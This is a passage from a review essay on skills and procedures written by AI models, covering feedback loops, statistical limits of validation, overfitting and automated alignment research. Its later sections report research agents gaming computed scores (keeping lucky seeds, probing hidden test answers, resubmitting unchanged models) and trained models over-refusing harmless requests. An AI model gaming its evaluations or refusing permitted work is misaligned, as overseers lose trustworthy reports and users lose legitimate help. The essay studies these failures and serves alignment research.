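Consider a judge that accepts 80% of good edits and 40% of bad ones, at a stage where a quarter of the proposed edits are good (the numbers are invented). Out of 100 edits, 25 are good and it accepts 20 of them. It also accepts 30 of the 75 bad ones. The share of accepted edits that are good is

20 / (20 + 30) = 40%

The judge is right far more often than chance, but most of the edits it accepts are bad because bad edits are three times as common as good ones. Suppose each good edit raises the pass rate by one point, each bad edit lowers it by one, and the effects add up. Accepting every edit would lower the pass rate by 50 points and following the judge would lower it by 10, so leaving the skill unchanged would be best. Following the judge would break even only if a good edit raised the pass rate 1.5 times as much as a bad edit lowered it.

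Rejecting more of the bad edits would help most. If the judge accepted every good edit, scores would still fall by 5 points. If it instead cut the share of bad edits it accepts from 40% to 20%, they would rise by 5 points.

The same judge is much more useful as a filter before a real test. Without it, someone would have to test all 100 edits to find the 25 good ones, which is four tests for each good edit. Testing only the 50 that the judge accepts finds 20 good ones, at 2.5 tests each. The other five good edits are never tested, but this loss is worth accepting when testing an edit takes much more work than generating a new one.

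Where no test exists, a judge's verdicts need another check, such as human ratings. Evans found that leading models agreed only weakly with scientists about research ideas, but a small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better.

Known results can serve the same purpose. In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), an agent judge has to pick a successful run from ten attempts that used skills. It picked a successful run 33.9% of the time without a written procedure for judging, but only 30.4% with the first version of one. Later versions, refined against the benchmark, raised the rate to 45.5%.

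## Does feedback from real tasks close the gap?

Models given feedback from graded attempts have written procedures that match or beat human-written ones in several comparisons. The gains are largest where failed attempts reveal a specific fault, and they nearly vanished in one test where the agent already had a sensible procedure. Agents' scores also vary so much from run to run that detecting a small improvement takes hundreds of attempts.

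### The feedback loop

Most methods repeat the same cycle. They need training tasks to learn from, validation tasks to choose between versions, and test tasks that aren't used until the end.

1. Run the solver on a batch of training tasks with the current procedure.
2. Save a record of each attempt and grade the result with a verifier.
3. Show the records and grades to an author model, which proposes an edit.
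4. Run the solver on the validation tasks with the edited procedure.
5. Keep the edit if the validation score rises. Otherwise, restore the previous version.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then run the best version on the test tasks.

Step 5 judges an edit by a measurement instead of a model's opinion, which is a poor guide. The details vary. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), for example, lets the author model make about four small edits at a time and shows it a list of rejected edits so that it doesn't propose them again.

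The author model usually sees more than a pass or fail, which carries little information. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the record of a failed attempt could include the verifier's comparison of the expected and actual outputs. This feedback can therefore give the model new facts as well as test its advice.

### Ten rounds of revision

The August 2026 study by Liu and colleagues gives the most detailed account of what happens over many rounds. It tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro on five benchmarks: SearchQA (short questions answered from web snippets), OfficeQA (questions about US Treasury bulletins), SpreadsheetBench, LiveMath (multiple-choice questions about recent mathematics papers) and DocVQA (questions about images of documents). DeepSeek could not read the images, so the study covered 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

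The loop ran three times for each combination, from the same starting skill and for up to ten rounds. The author model saw successes and failures in one run, only failures in another, and only successes in the third. The same model wrote the edits and attempted the tasks. The 42 runs produced 388 candidate skills, and 55 of them, about one in seven, set a new validation record.

Liu and colleagues then chose the skill with the best validation score for each combination, which was a revised skill in 11 cases and the starting skill in three. The table shows how the 11 revised skills changed the score, in percentage points. The robustness tests used familiar tasks with altered wording, added distractions or a changed output format, and the transfer tests used new tasks.

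| Model | Benchmark | Feedback | Validation | Test | Robustness | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | SearchQA | Both | +2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 | +5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | OfficeQA | Both | +10.2 | +6.8 | +11.3 | +11.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | SpreadsheetBench | Failures | +41.0 | +35.6 | +35.5 | +28.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | LiveMath | Failures | +5.7 | −6.6 | +8.3 | −16.7 |
| Gemini | SearchQA | Both | +3.0 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +1.5 |
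| Gemini | SpreadsheetBench | Both | +43.6 | +37.7 | +43.8 | +25.5 |
| Gemini | LiveMath | Both | +31.4 | +22.6 | +18.5 | +16.7 |
| Gemini | DocVQA | Both | +1.9 | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek | SearchQA | Both | +2.0 | +0.9 | −0.2 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek | SpreadsheetBench | Both | +38.5 | +28.8 | +32.3 | +21.1 |
| DeepSeek | LiveMath | Both | +14.3 | +10.4 | +8.2 | +33.3 |

Nine of the 11 skills improved the test score, nine improved robustness, and nine improved transfer, but only seven improved both robustness and transfer. The transfer figures for LiveMath are weak evidence because they come from only six tasks.

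SpreadsheetBench accounts for about three quarters of the total test gain, and the other eight skills gained 4.6 points on average. In the failed spreadsheet attempts, the agent wrote formulas that left required cells empty when the verifier read the file. GPT-5.5's revised skill told the agent to write the values, reopen the file and check the cells. This instruction helped more than extra attempts did. GPT-5.5 solved 85.8% of the tasks in a single attempt with the revised skill, compared with 54.8% at least once in four attempts with the starting skill. When it kept revising its own answer without a grade, it ended at 45.2%.

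All 11 selected skills came from feedback that included failures. Successes alone don't show what needs to change, and the model writing the skill can turn a coincidence into a rule. On LiveMath, DeepSeek used eight successful attempts to write an instruction for the solver to give the full text of its chosen option instead of the letter. The validation score fell from 40.0% to 11.4%.

Successes alone can still be useful. On SearchQA with GPT-5.5, the skill based only on successes solved one fewer of the 200 validation tasks than the selected skill. When Liu and colleagues extended the benchmark to eight models, they selected a success-only skill for two of them.

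The paper describes the process as a search filtered by validation, not as steady improvement. The first four rounds produced 38 of the 55 record scores, but six of the 11 selected skills first appeared in rounds six to nine. GPT-5.5's SearchQA skill reached 81.0% in round one, and seven unsuccessful candidates followed before one reached 82.0% in round nine. That gain is two tasks out of 200, so some late records may reflect more chances at a lucky score.

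### Comparisons with human-written skills

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Yang and colleagues had expert-written skills to compare with. The table shows GPT-5.5's scores on the same five benchmarks and on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. GEPA is an earlier method that rewrites prompts based on records of runs.

| Benchmark | No skill | Model-written in one pass | GEPA | Human-written | SkillOpt |
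|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 77.7% | 80.9% | 84.8% | 81.8% | 87.3% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 41.8% | 43.2% | 73.6% | 72.9% | 80.7% |
| OfficeQA | 33.1% | 51.7% | 63.9% | 66.9% | 72.1% |
| DocVQA | 78.8% | 89.6% | 89.1% | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| LiveMath | 37.6% | 40.0% | 43.2% | 38.4% | 66.9% |
| ALFWorld | 83.6% | 93.3% | 85.8% | 91.8% | 95.5% |
| Average | 58.8% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 73.7% | 82.3% |

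Without feedback, the model-written skill improved scores about half as much as the human-written one. With feedback, GEPA matched the human skill and SkillOpt beat it. SkillOpt also beat the human skills on average with each of the six other solver models. More training tasks helped on some benchmarks. For example, SkillOpt's spreadsheet score rose from 47.5% with one training task to 78.0% with the full training set.

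The human skills were short, at 145 to 516 tokens, and Yang and colleagues point out that such skills cannot correct failures that appear only when the solver runs. The comparison therefore favours the methods with feedback. It also provides a rare comparison of skills written by people and by a model without feedback. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the human skill beat the one-pass skill by about 7 points with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.2 as the solver. The lead was only about 1 point with the two smaller GPT models, and the human skill was 2 to 5 points behind with two Qwen models.

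*WikiSkill* describes a loop that also keeps a permanent record of faults found and edits tried. Starting from no skill, the loop raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average over five benchmarks from 49.5% to 68.1% and Qwen-3.6-27B's from 39.4% to 63.3%. These figures are averaged over three complete repetitions, so they are more reliable than most results of this kind. In a test on four benchmarks, removing the record lowered Gemini's average from 63.7% to 48.7%.

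Published rankings of these methods deserve some caution. Yang and colleagues report that SkillOpt beat or tied every rival in all 52 comparisons they made, but in *WikiSkill*'s experiments, the older EvoSkill method had a higher average than SkillOpt for three of the five models.

*SelfEvoSkill* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) improved expert-written skills without any outside grading. An agent attempts a task once with the skill and once without it. A model compares the records of the two attempts and marks which passages of the skill to change or protect, and fixed checks reject any edit that breaks an explicit requirement of the task. One skill for anonymising papers rejected results that kept too little of the original text, but its limit was stricter than the task's. The revised skill used the task's 60% limit, and the score rose from 0 to 1.

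On 89 SkillsBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 40.9% with no skill, 56.7% with the expert's skill and 73.9% with the revised skill. Comparing a run with the skill to a run without it seems to help. In a separate test with GLM-5.2, that pairing led to a score of 64.0%, while two runs with the skill led to 59.4%.

This is weaker evidence about writing procedures than the 17-point lead over experts suggests. The method starts from the expert's skill and revises it, with up to five pairs of practice runs, on the same task used for the test. Gao and colleagues also report the better of two results in every condition. They show that an agent can usefully adapt an expert's general advice to one problem, but the expert still has to write the advice.

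### When the starting procedure is already good

GPT-5.5's average test gain on the same five benchmarks was 7.6 points in Liu and colleagues' study and 25.8 in Yang and colleagues'. On two of the benchmarks, the gains differ mainly because the agents started at different scores. On OfficeQA, Yang and colleagues' agent rose from 33.1% to 72.1%, and Liu and colleagues' from 62.8% to 69.6%. On DocVQA, Liu and colleagues' starting skill already scored 92.0%, slightly above SkillOpt's final 91.2%. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different samples of tasks, but it suggests that much of the improvement consists of basic habits that a decent starting skill already includes.

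Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* They ran GEPA, SkillOpt and SkillAdam on long tasks involving computer terminals, customer service and business workflows. Every run started from the same public, hand-written skill, which tells the agent to check its work before declaring it finished. The 16 revised skills scored an average of 0.1 points higher than this starting skill.

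For one model, SkillOpt and GEPA also started from a text of only three words. They gained nothing on customer service, but on business workflows they gained 18.3 and 19.4 points, matching the runs that started from the hand-written skill. Those runs had scored 5.6 and 4.2 points above the hand-written skill itself, so on this benchmark feedback made up for the missing advice and improved on it slightly.

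The hand-written skill widened the range of tasks the agents could do, but revising it did not widen the range further. With the hand-written skill, the agents solved 36 tasks that they had never solved without a skill, and could no longer solve 13 others. Across the revised skills, they gained 57 tasks compared with the hand-written one and lost 62. The revisions also made the agents read about 16% more input, because nearly all the edits added rules and about half of these rules required the agent to check its work again.

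### How many runs does it take to detect a small gain?

Suppose a skill's pass rate is near 50% and an edit raises it by 5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with the usual 5% significance test, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 runs

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A single run's outcome has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, and the factor of 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both versions' scores. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so detecting a 10-point gain takes about a quarter as many runs as detecting a 5-point gain.

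This formula assumes that every run is independent. Running both versions on the same tasks is cheaper, because it removes the luck of one version drawing easier tasks than the other. Tasks that both versions pass, or both fail, then add no noise. If b is the share of tasks that the edit fixes and c the share that it breaks, the gain is b − c, and the comparison needs about

n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)² tasks

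where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84 before rounding. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, revised skills changed the outcome of about 16% of tasks. If an edit fixes 10.5% and breaks 5.5%, the comparison needs 7.85 × 0.1575 / 0.0025, or about 495 tasks, each run once with each version. Pairing saves less when outcomes vary more from run to run.

Even the paired design needs far more runs than is practical for most loops. Testing a starting skill and ten edits would take about 5,400 runs, while Liu and colleagues' ten rounds on SpreadsheetBench took about 800, including training. Their 39 validation tasks were plenty to show that their spreadsheet skill helped, since it doubled the number of tasks passed from 16 to 32, but 39 tasks are far too few to tell a 5-point gain from chance. GPT-5.5's LiveMath skill was selected because it passed two more of 35 validation tasks, and it then lost 6.6 points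 on the test.

### Picking the best of many edits

Picking the version with the highest score makes the noise worse, because that version was probably lucky as well as good. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, an unchanged skill went through validation eight times and scored between 71.4% and 83.7% on 49 tasks. Its official starting score was 77.6%, so judging by scores alone would have shown a 6-point gain for the same file. Liu and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing the files, but that check cannot detect edits that change the text without improving it.

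If eight versions are equally good and each score has a random error with standard deviation s, the best score will on average be about 1.42 × s above the true value. The eight runs above had a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so the expected overstatement is 5.5 points. Testing more edits increases this overstatement.

Zhou and colleagues simulated how the acceptance rules of real methods treat edits that do nothing. A rule that accepts any edit with a higher score in one run let through 24% to 41% of them. For the nine skills learned with one of their two models, useless edits would have had a 25% to 94% chance of matching or beating the reported validation gain. When an edit had to score higher a second time, 6% to 17% of the useless edits got through. This stricter rule still kept 55% to 94% of the edits that truly solved two more tasks.

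A strict rule can also reject useful versions. Tong, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *AtomSearch* that the best version in 67% of their searches descended from one that was not the top scorer at its stage. *EvoSkill v2* (2026) tests the last version of a skill and reports that choosing by validation score would not have done better overall. Validation is still the best protection against harmful edits, but with small task sets it is a poor way to rank good ones. Only tasks not used in the selection give an unbiased score.

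### Advice that fits the training tasks too closely

Gains can also shrink because the skill's author turns a detail of the training tasks into a general rule. Piao and colleagues compared six methods on six benchmarks, with the same model and the same division into training and test tasks, which produced 36 skills. Of the 21 skills that improved training scores, five kept the whole gain on new tasks of the same type, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. With ten of the 36 skills, the model scored lower on the test than it did with no skill.

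One paper proposes a method that revises a guide on how to write skills. The method keeps an edit only if it fixes more than twice as many validation tasks as it breaks. It beat the best existing method on every benchmark, by 4.3 to 22.5 points. However, it could retry each task once and the other methods could not, so some of its lead may come from the retries.

*VISE* (2026) tests skills on the tasks they came from and on variants of those tasks. Skills from a method called Trace Evo kept most of their benefit, scoring 61.8 on the original tasks and 58.8 on the variants. Skills from CoEvoSkills fell from 49.4 to 36.6, below the 41.1 that the agent scored on the variants without a skill.

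A skill can also fit one model too closely. In *WikiSkill*'s experiments, a spreadsheet skill developed by the small Qwen-3.5-4B cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 50.5% to 18.1%. The skill contained workarounds, such as writing Python commands on a single line, that helped the small model avoid errors but kept the stronger one from writing complete scripts.

### Keeping a procedure in good condition

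A procedure that works can deteriorate as a model keeps revising it. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), which presents a method for building up an agent's instructions from experience, reports that repeatedly rewriting the whole text gradually erases details. Its method adds and changes separate entries instead. Yang and colleagues also found a modest decline when they removed SkillOpt's limit on the number of edits, with scores falling by 2 to 4 points on three benchmarks.

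It is also unclear how much agents gain from storing experience as skills. *ContinualSkillBench* has agents work through 100 related tasks in each of five fields. Doing the tasks in sequence generally helped, but agents that only kept earlier tasks and feedback in context did about as well on average as agents that maintained explicit skills. Skills worked better on tasks that needed a reusable procedure or a precise output. Weaker models tended to collect many skills that each applied to only one task.

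Giving an agent more resources can make it perform worse. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) gives agents a growing set of tools, skills and specialist helper agents over 802 tasks. Agents sometimes failed tasks they had solved before the additions. The largest loss, 34.7%, occurred when helper agents were added, not skills. Methods that let agents learn along the way gave inconsistent results, and those that best preserved old abilities often adapted poorly to new resources.

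A skill can go out of date even if nobody edits it, because software commands, facts and organisations' policies change. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) reports that skills for specific code repositories become obsolete without any visible sign when a new version comes out, and that leading agents struggle to update them even with the official list of code changes. Human authors also have to maintain their skills. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) reports that most revisions on GitHub improve skills that work but are incomplete or hard to use, and that frequent revision is concentrated in a few complex skills closely tied to a project.

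*Agent Skills Under Change* (November 2026) describes a method for updating skills through small, targeted edits. A model works out what kind of change has occurred, edits only the affected parts and checks whatever depends on them. It then replays tasks to confirm that the repair works and that old abilities survive. Targeted edits passed the checks on the first try more often than general-purpose edits, by 29.7 points for Qwen3.7-Plus and 9.4 for GLM-5.2. In a separate test on four sequences of changes, the complete method passed every check on the updated skills, while rewriting everything passed 87.5%. The method also used 95.6% fewer tokens than rewriting everything. Four sequences are too few to show that the method is reliable, but the result supports changing as little as possible.

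### Did the experts have feedback that the models lacked?

The main comparisons in SkillsBench and SkillLearnBench are between skills that people had tested and untested first drafts by models. SkillsBench reviewers tried out the experts' skills before accepting a task, and SkillLearnBench researchers revised human skills that did not work well enough. The models wrote their skills in a single pass, without any results from trying them.

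An expert also draws on feedback that predates the benchmark. A hydrologist recommends the Log-Pearson distribution because the profession has spent decades testing methods against real floods. The model was trained on text about the method, but it hasn't had feedback showing that its own first choice fails.

Lack of feedback therefore explains a substantial part of the gap, and perhaps most of it where the main obstacle is an output format or a missing check. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, model-written skills scored 7 points below human-written ones without feedback and almost 9 points above them with it. But in the comparison without feedback, people could not learn from the solver's failures either, so they were also contributing something else, at least for the larger GPT models.

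Feedback should help least on the tasks where experts help most. An agent that passes the flood task once in 54 attempts gives the author almost no successes to learn from. The author can learn from a failing grade that the list of stations is wrong, but not which distribution is right. If the verifier reveals more, such as the correct values, the author is also getting new knowledge, and we can no longer separate the two explanations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their loop on SkillsBench or SkillLearnBench.

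A fair comparison would give experts and models the same number of graded attempts on some versions of a specialised task, then test their skills on other versions. If the experts kept their lead, their knowledge would matter more than the testing they had been able to do.

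## What does this mean for automated alignment research?

Alignment research is the work of getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend, for example by not deceiving users. In automated alignment research, AI agents do part of this work, such as proposing methods, running experiments and interpreting the results. They also write procedures that they or other agents follow later, and these could have the same weaknesses as other model-written skills. A score computed by a program can help correct a bad procedure, and agents have already done good research with such scores while relying on documents they wrote themselves. But if only an expert's opinion could reveal a fault, agents might follow a bad protocol for a long time.

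No published study has compared agents that follow an alignment protocol they wrote themselves with agents that have an expert's protocol or none. The nearest evidence comes from research agents that wrote such documents during other experiments.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic argues that safety research needs automation to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. In an early experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Its measure is the performance gap recovered:

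PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the strong model's score after training on the weak teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is its score after training on correct labels. With hypothetical scores of 60% for the teacher, 75% for the student and 80% for the ceiling, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents, who shared findings and code through a forum, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

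Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. These include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Five agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposes a training method, trains the model for about 30 minutes and submits it to a separate evaluator, which scores it on three to five benchmarks. Every attempt starts in a fresh session, so the agents depend heavily on written documents:

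| Document | Written by | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing on the failure, benchmarks and rules | Researchers | Every research agent |
| Survey of published methods | Four Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, with later additions by research agents | Every research agent |
| Memory file of past attempts and scores | A research agent | The same agent in its next session |
| "Mini-paper" describing a method before any result | A research agent | A model that checks it against the code, and human readers |
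| Forum posts with code and scores | Research agents | The other research agents |

The survey entries closely resemble skills. A revised version of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reproduces an entry that a research agent added while working on sycophancy. The entry describes a training method and when it should help, and gives numbered steps with settings such as the learning rate.

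The top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The agents also outdid 28 human researchers on all seven failures for which the humans proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The study shows that agents can do useful alignment research while relying on their own notes, but it doesn't show how much the notes contributed.

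In a small experiment that bears on this question, Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy work with parts of the set-up missing. They measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the best method closed. Without internet access, agents closed 29.4% of the gap when they had the survey and 20.7% without the survey. The difference of 8.7 percentage points suggests that the survey helps, but each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same condition differ by more than that. With the full set-up, which included both the survey and internet access, agents closed only 23.3%. The survey also draws on published papers, so even a real benefit wouldn't show that agents can write good protocols from memory.

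### Sorting protocols by their feedback

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) sorts research tasks by how well people can judge the results. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria. Fuzzy tasks don't, though people can still judge some of them reliably, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

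Protocols can be sorted in a similar way. Imagine that an agent writes three of them:

- An experiment plan for training a strong model with a weak teacher. A program computes the PGR within hours.
- Instructions for auditing a model for deception. Another model follows them, invents situations and rates the replies. The rating is a proxy for how the model will treat real users, which becomes clear only later, if at all.
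- A rubric for judging whether a set of experiments shows that a new model is safe to release. Only an expert's opinion can show whether the rubric is right, and the expert may have the same blind spots.

The four explanations for weak model-written procedures predict different faults in each:

| Explanation | Experiment plan | Audit instructions | Safety rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Omits a quirk of the model or software | Cover known forms of deception but miss new ones | Has no criterion for a risk that nobody has described |
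| Know-how that resists description | Omits checks that good researchers make by habit | Don't convey what makes a situation believable | Includes only the reasons that experts can state |
| Poor judgement of its own text | Commits to an idea that merely sounds principled | Favour situations that produce dramatic transcripts | Looks sound to the model that wrote it |
| Lack of feedback | Does little harm if the agent can run enough trials | Reward whatever improves the rating | Keeps all its other faults |

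The same omission becomes more serious as feedback gets weaker. One human researcher's proposal for the Gemma-2-2B model specified a slower way of computing attention (a central operation in language models), because faster software skips a step this model needs, which corrupts the training. Without that line, the plan would probably produce a bad score, which would prompt the agent to look for the cause. If a safety rubric lacks an equally important line, its grades may still look normal, so the agent might not notice the problem.

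### Plans that a score can correct

An agent with a computed score can start from a poor plan and improve it. Wen and colleagues found that this worked better than planning in detail beforehand. When they had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas before the work began, the agents made much less progress than when they started from broad directions and developed ideas along the way. The ideas in the pool clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded principled failed in practice. The agents committed to them early and wasted computing time that they could have redirected after the first bad results.

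This is the closest published result to a test of self-written research plans, and it fits the finding that skills work poorly when models write them before attempting a task. But it comes from preliminary development runs, and Wen and colleagues give no scores for it.

The agents in those runs also did worse with a human-written procedure than with no prescribed workflow. The procedure was a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding, a quick test, full training and analysis. Without it, the agents ran small experiments to test an idea's main assumption before committing to full training. Chen and colleagues likewise found that 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 that didn't.

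The advantage of expert-written skills may not extend to every kind of research guidance. The skill for the flood task gave agents a method they rarely chose by themselves, whereas a general workflow mostly lists steps they already take, in an order that may not suit the problem. Broad human guidance did help in one case, where nine agents that each received a different research direction improved faster and reached a higher PGR than nine that received none.

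A computed score can still mislead. Wen and colleagues' agents tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. They also worked out some of the hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Anthropic's production systems, it gained only 0.5 points, within the noise. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score.

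### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. The model being tested works on a machine-learning problem by describing experiments in words. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carries them out, so the model's own programming ability matters less. Each of the eight problems has a budget of 40 hours on one graphics processor. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt is the baseline.

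The main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time to reach the same score

A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models can therefore direct a series of experiments more efficiently than a strong human expert when results can be scored quickly and reliably.

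Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or just noise. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied between repetitions, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. A model that doesn't take this precaution probably won't write it into a protocol either, although an expert could add it in one sentence.

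Written plans may help, but the evidence is weak. Jaffe and Sherburn made a version of Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, and it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so the difference may be due to chance. This version also thought more and searched the literature more widely, and either could explain a real gain.

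### When a protocol defines success

Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of their problems. The models were told that a hidden score existed but not how to compute it. In almost every run, they built their own test sets, so they wrote the rule for judging their own progress.

The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four problems. The experts never worked without the score, so their multiplier might have fallen just as much without it. The models' test sets are more informative than the averages. Opus 4.5 mostly took examples from its own training data, and the resulting scores were often poor predictors of the real ones. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden test, which is more sensible.

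A faulty measure is dangerous because the agent uses it to find faults. Chen and colleagues' work on jailbreaks illustrates the risk. They gave agents benchmarks that reward a model for refusing harmful requests, and separately checked whether the model still answered harmless ones. On the HarmBench benchmark, methods that failed this check closed 80.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. In the worst case, the trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests, although the researchers required at least 58%.

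If an agent had written the grading rubric and left out the check on harmless requests, its score would have risen as the model became useless. Nothing in the score would have prompted the agent to revise the rubric, and more rounds of feedback would have made the result worse.

A measure can also be too narrow. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text that a model processes), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so training made the model worse on the second.

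The audit instructions in the second example would probably fail more gradually. Chen and colleagues also tested their methods with Petri, a tool in which one model holds conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour and a judge model rates the misbehaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For deception, a method near the bottom of the benchmark ranking scored 8.1 in the audit, one near the middle scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. The middle-ranked methods were much safer in the audit than the low-ranked ones, but the winners scored about the same as the middle-ranked methods. These figures cover only two failures and a few methods for each, and the small models may have had little room left to improve.

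The Petri audit is also a proxy, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge. If agents wrote the audit's instructions and then trained models to pass it, the audit could lose its value in the same way as the benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in a metric written by an agent would affect all later research that uses the metric. They also expect such flaws to be hard to spot, because developers train models on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest.

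A shared rubric also makes separate results less independent. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a model is safe, and ten experiments each give a result that is twice as likely if it is safe. If the experiments are independent, the odds become:

2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%

If all ten depend on the same rubric so much that they are either all valid or all invalid, they count as one experiment, and the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%. These numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem for ten papers that share a hidden assumption. Nobody has measured how often this happens in automated research, so their argument is a prediction.

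### Do agents benefit from their own research notes?

Notes handed to the next agent usually get delayed feedback, because the reader's result also depends on many other things. The best test so far, *LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), uses problems with a computed score. An agent writes a program, receives a score, and rewrites a single document of lessons before each new attempt. The document describes the approaches tried, the details that mattered and the most promising next step. A separate log keeps every program and result unchanged, and the agent can look up to five records before each attempt.

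On 49 computer-science problems, this method beat the best of three rival search methods by 6.1 points with one model and 6.9 with another, at similar cost. The comparison tested the notes and the log together, so it doesn't show how much the notes contributed. The notes are designed to help the agent find the original records, not to replace them.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which an agent had to read its whole research log at the start of every session. When the log became too long to use well, the agent began to write a summary of "empirical laws" and regenerated it periodically. Repeated rewriting can remove unfamiliar details, as it did with experts' skills, but this agent still had to read the log as well as the summary. *AutoSci* (2026) describes a research system that goes further by turning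 recurring feedback into new versions of its own skills, protocols and prompts.

Notes can also preserve the wrong result. In *From Trajectories to Evidence*, Zhuang, Lao and colleagues (2026) had agents adapt methods from 30 papers to a recommendation system at the Chinese technology company Kuaishou. In 26 cases a later round of work improved on the first, but in 22 the last round was worse than an earlier one. A note that described only the final version would often have left out a better one.

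Their system therefore keeps a finding only if the experiment ran as intended, the change can account for the effect, and the note states the conditions under which the finding held. Even so, the agent had trouble judging when a stored finding applied to a new case, as Ryle's weak chess player does with his maxims.

A correct instruction may also have no effect. In one system described in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), a human researcher maintained a file of findings and prohibitions for the agent. The file ruled out training for 100 epochs (passes through the data), but the agent tried it at least six times.

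### Reasons to expect better protocols

Much alignment research can use computed scores. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because they can be scored this way, and they accept that their results may not extend to open-ended work that people find hard to judge. Where scores can be computed, a weak first plan matters little if the agent can test another half an hour later. But people still had to choose the scores. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. If they are right, the field will need expert knowledge less for developing methods and more for defining success.

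Agents can also write procedures from published work, as Chen and colleagues' survey writers did. This should help with established methods such as standard training techniques. It will help less with a new failure in a frontier model, because nobody will have published a way to detect or treat it.

Newer models may write better protocols. The leading models' TasteVal multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and most of the results on model-written skills come from models older than Opus 5.5. However, choosing good experiments is a different ability from writing instructions for another agent. In Epoch AI's recent trial, even the newest models tended to prefer their own output to better human work.

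The most direct evidence in favour of agent-written protocols comes from teams of agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The teams' programs missed more cases than the single agents' programs did.

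In some runs, the manager first wrote a safety specification and shared it with the programmers. Across the five models tested, the changes in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team, were:

| Set-up | Change (pp) |
|---|---|
| Safety specification | +15 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24 |
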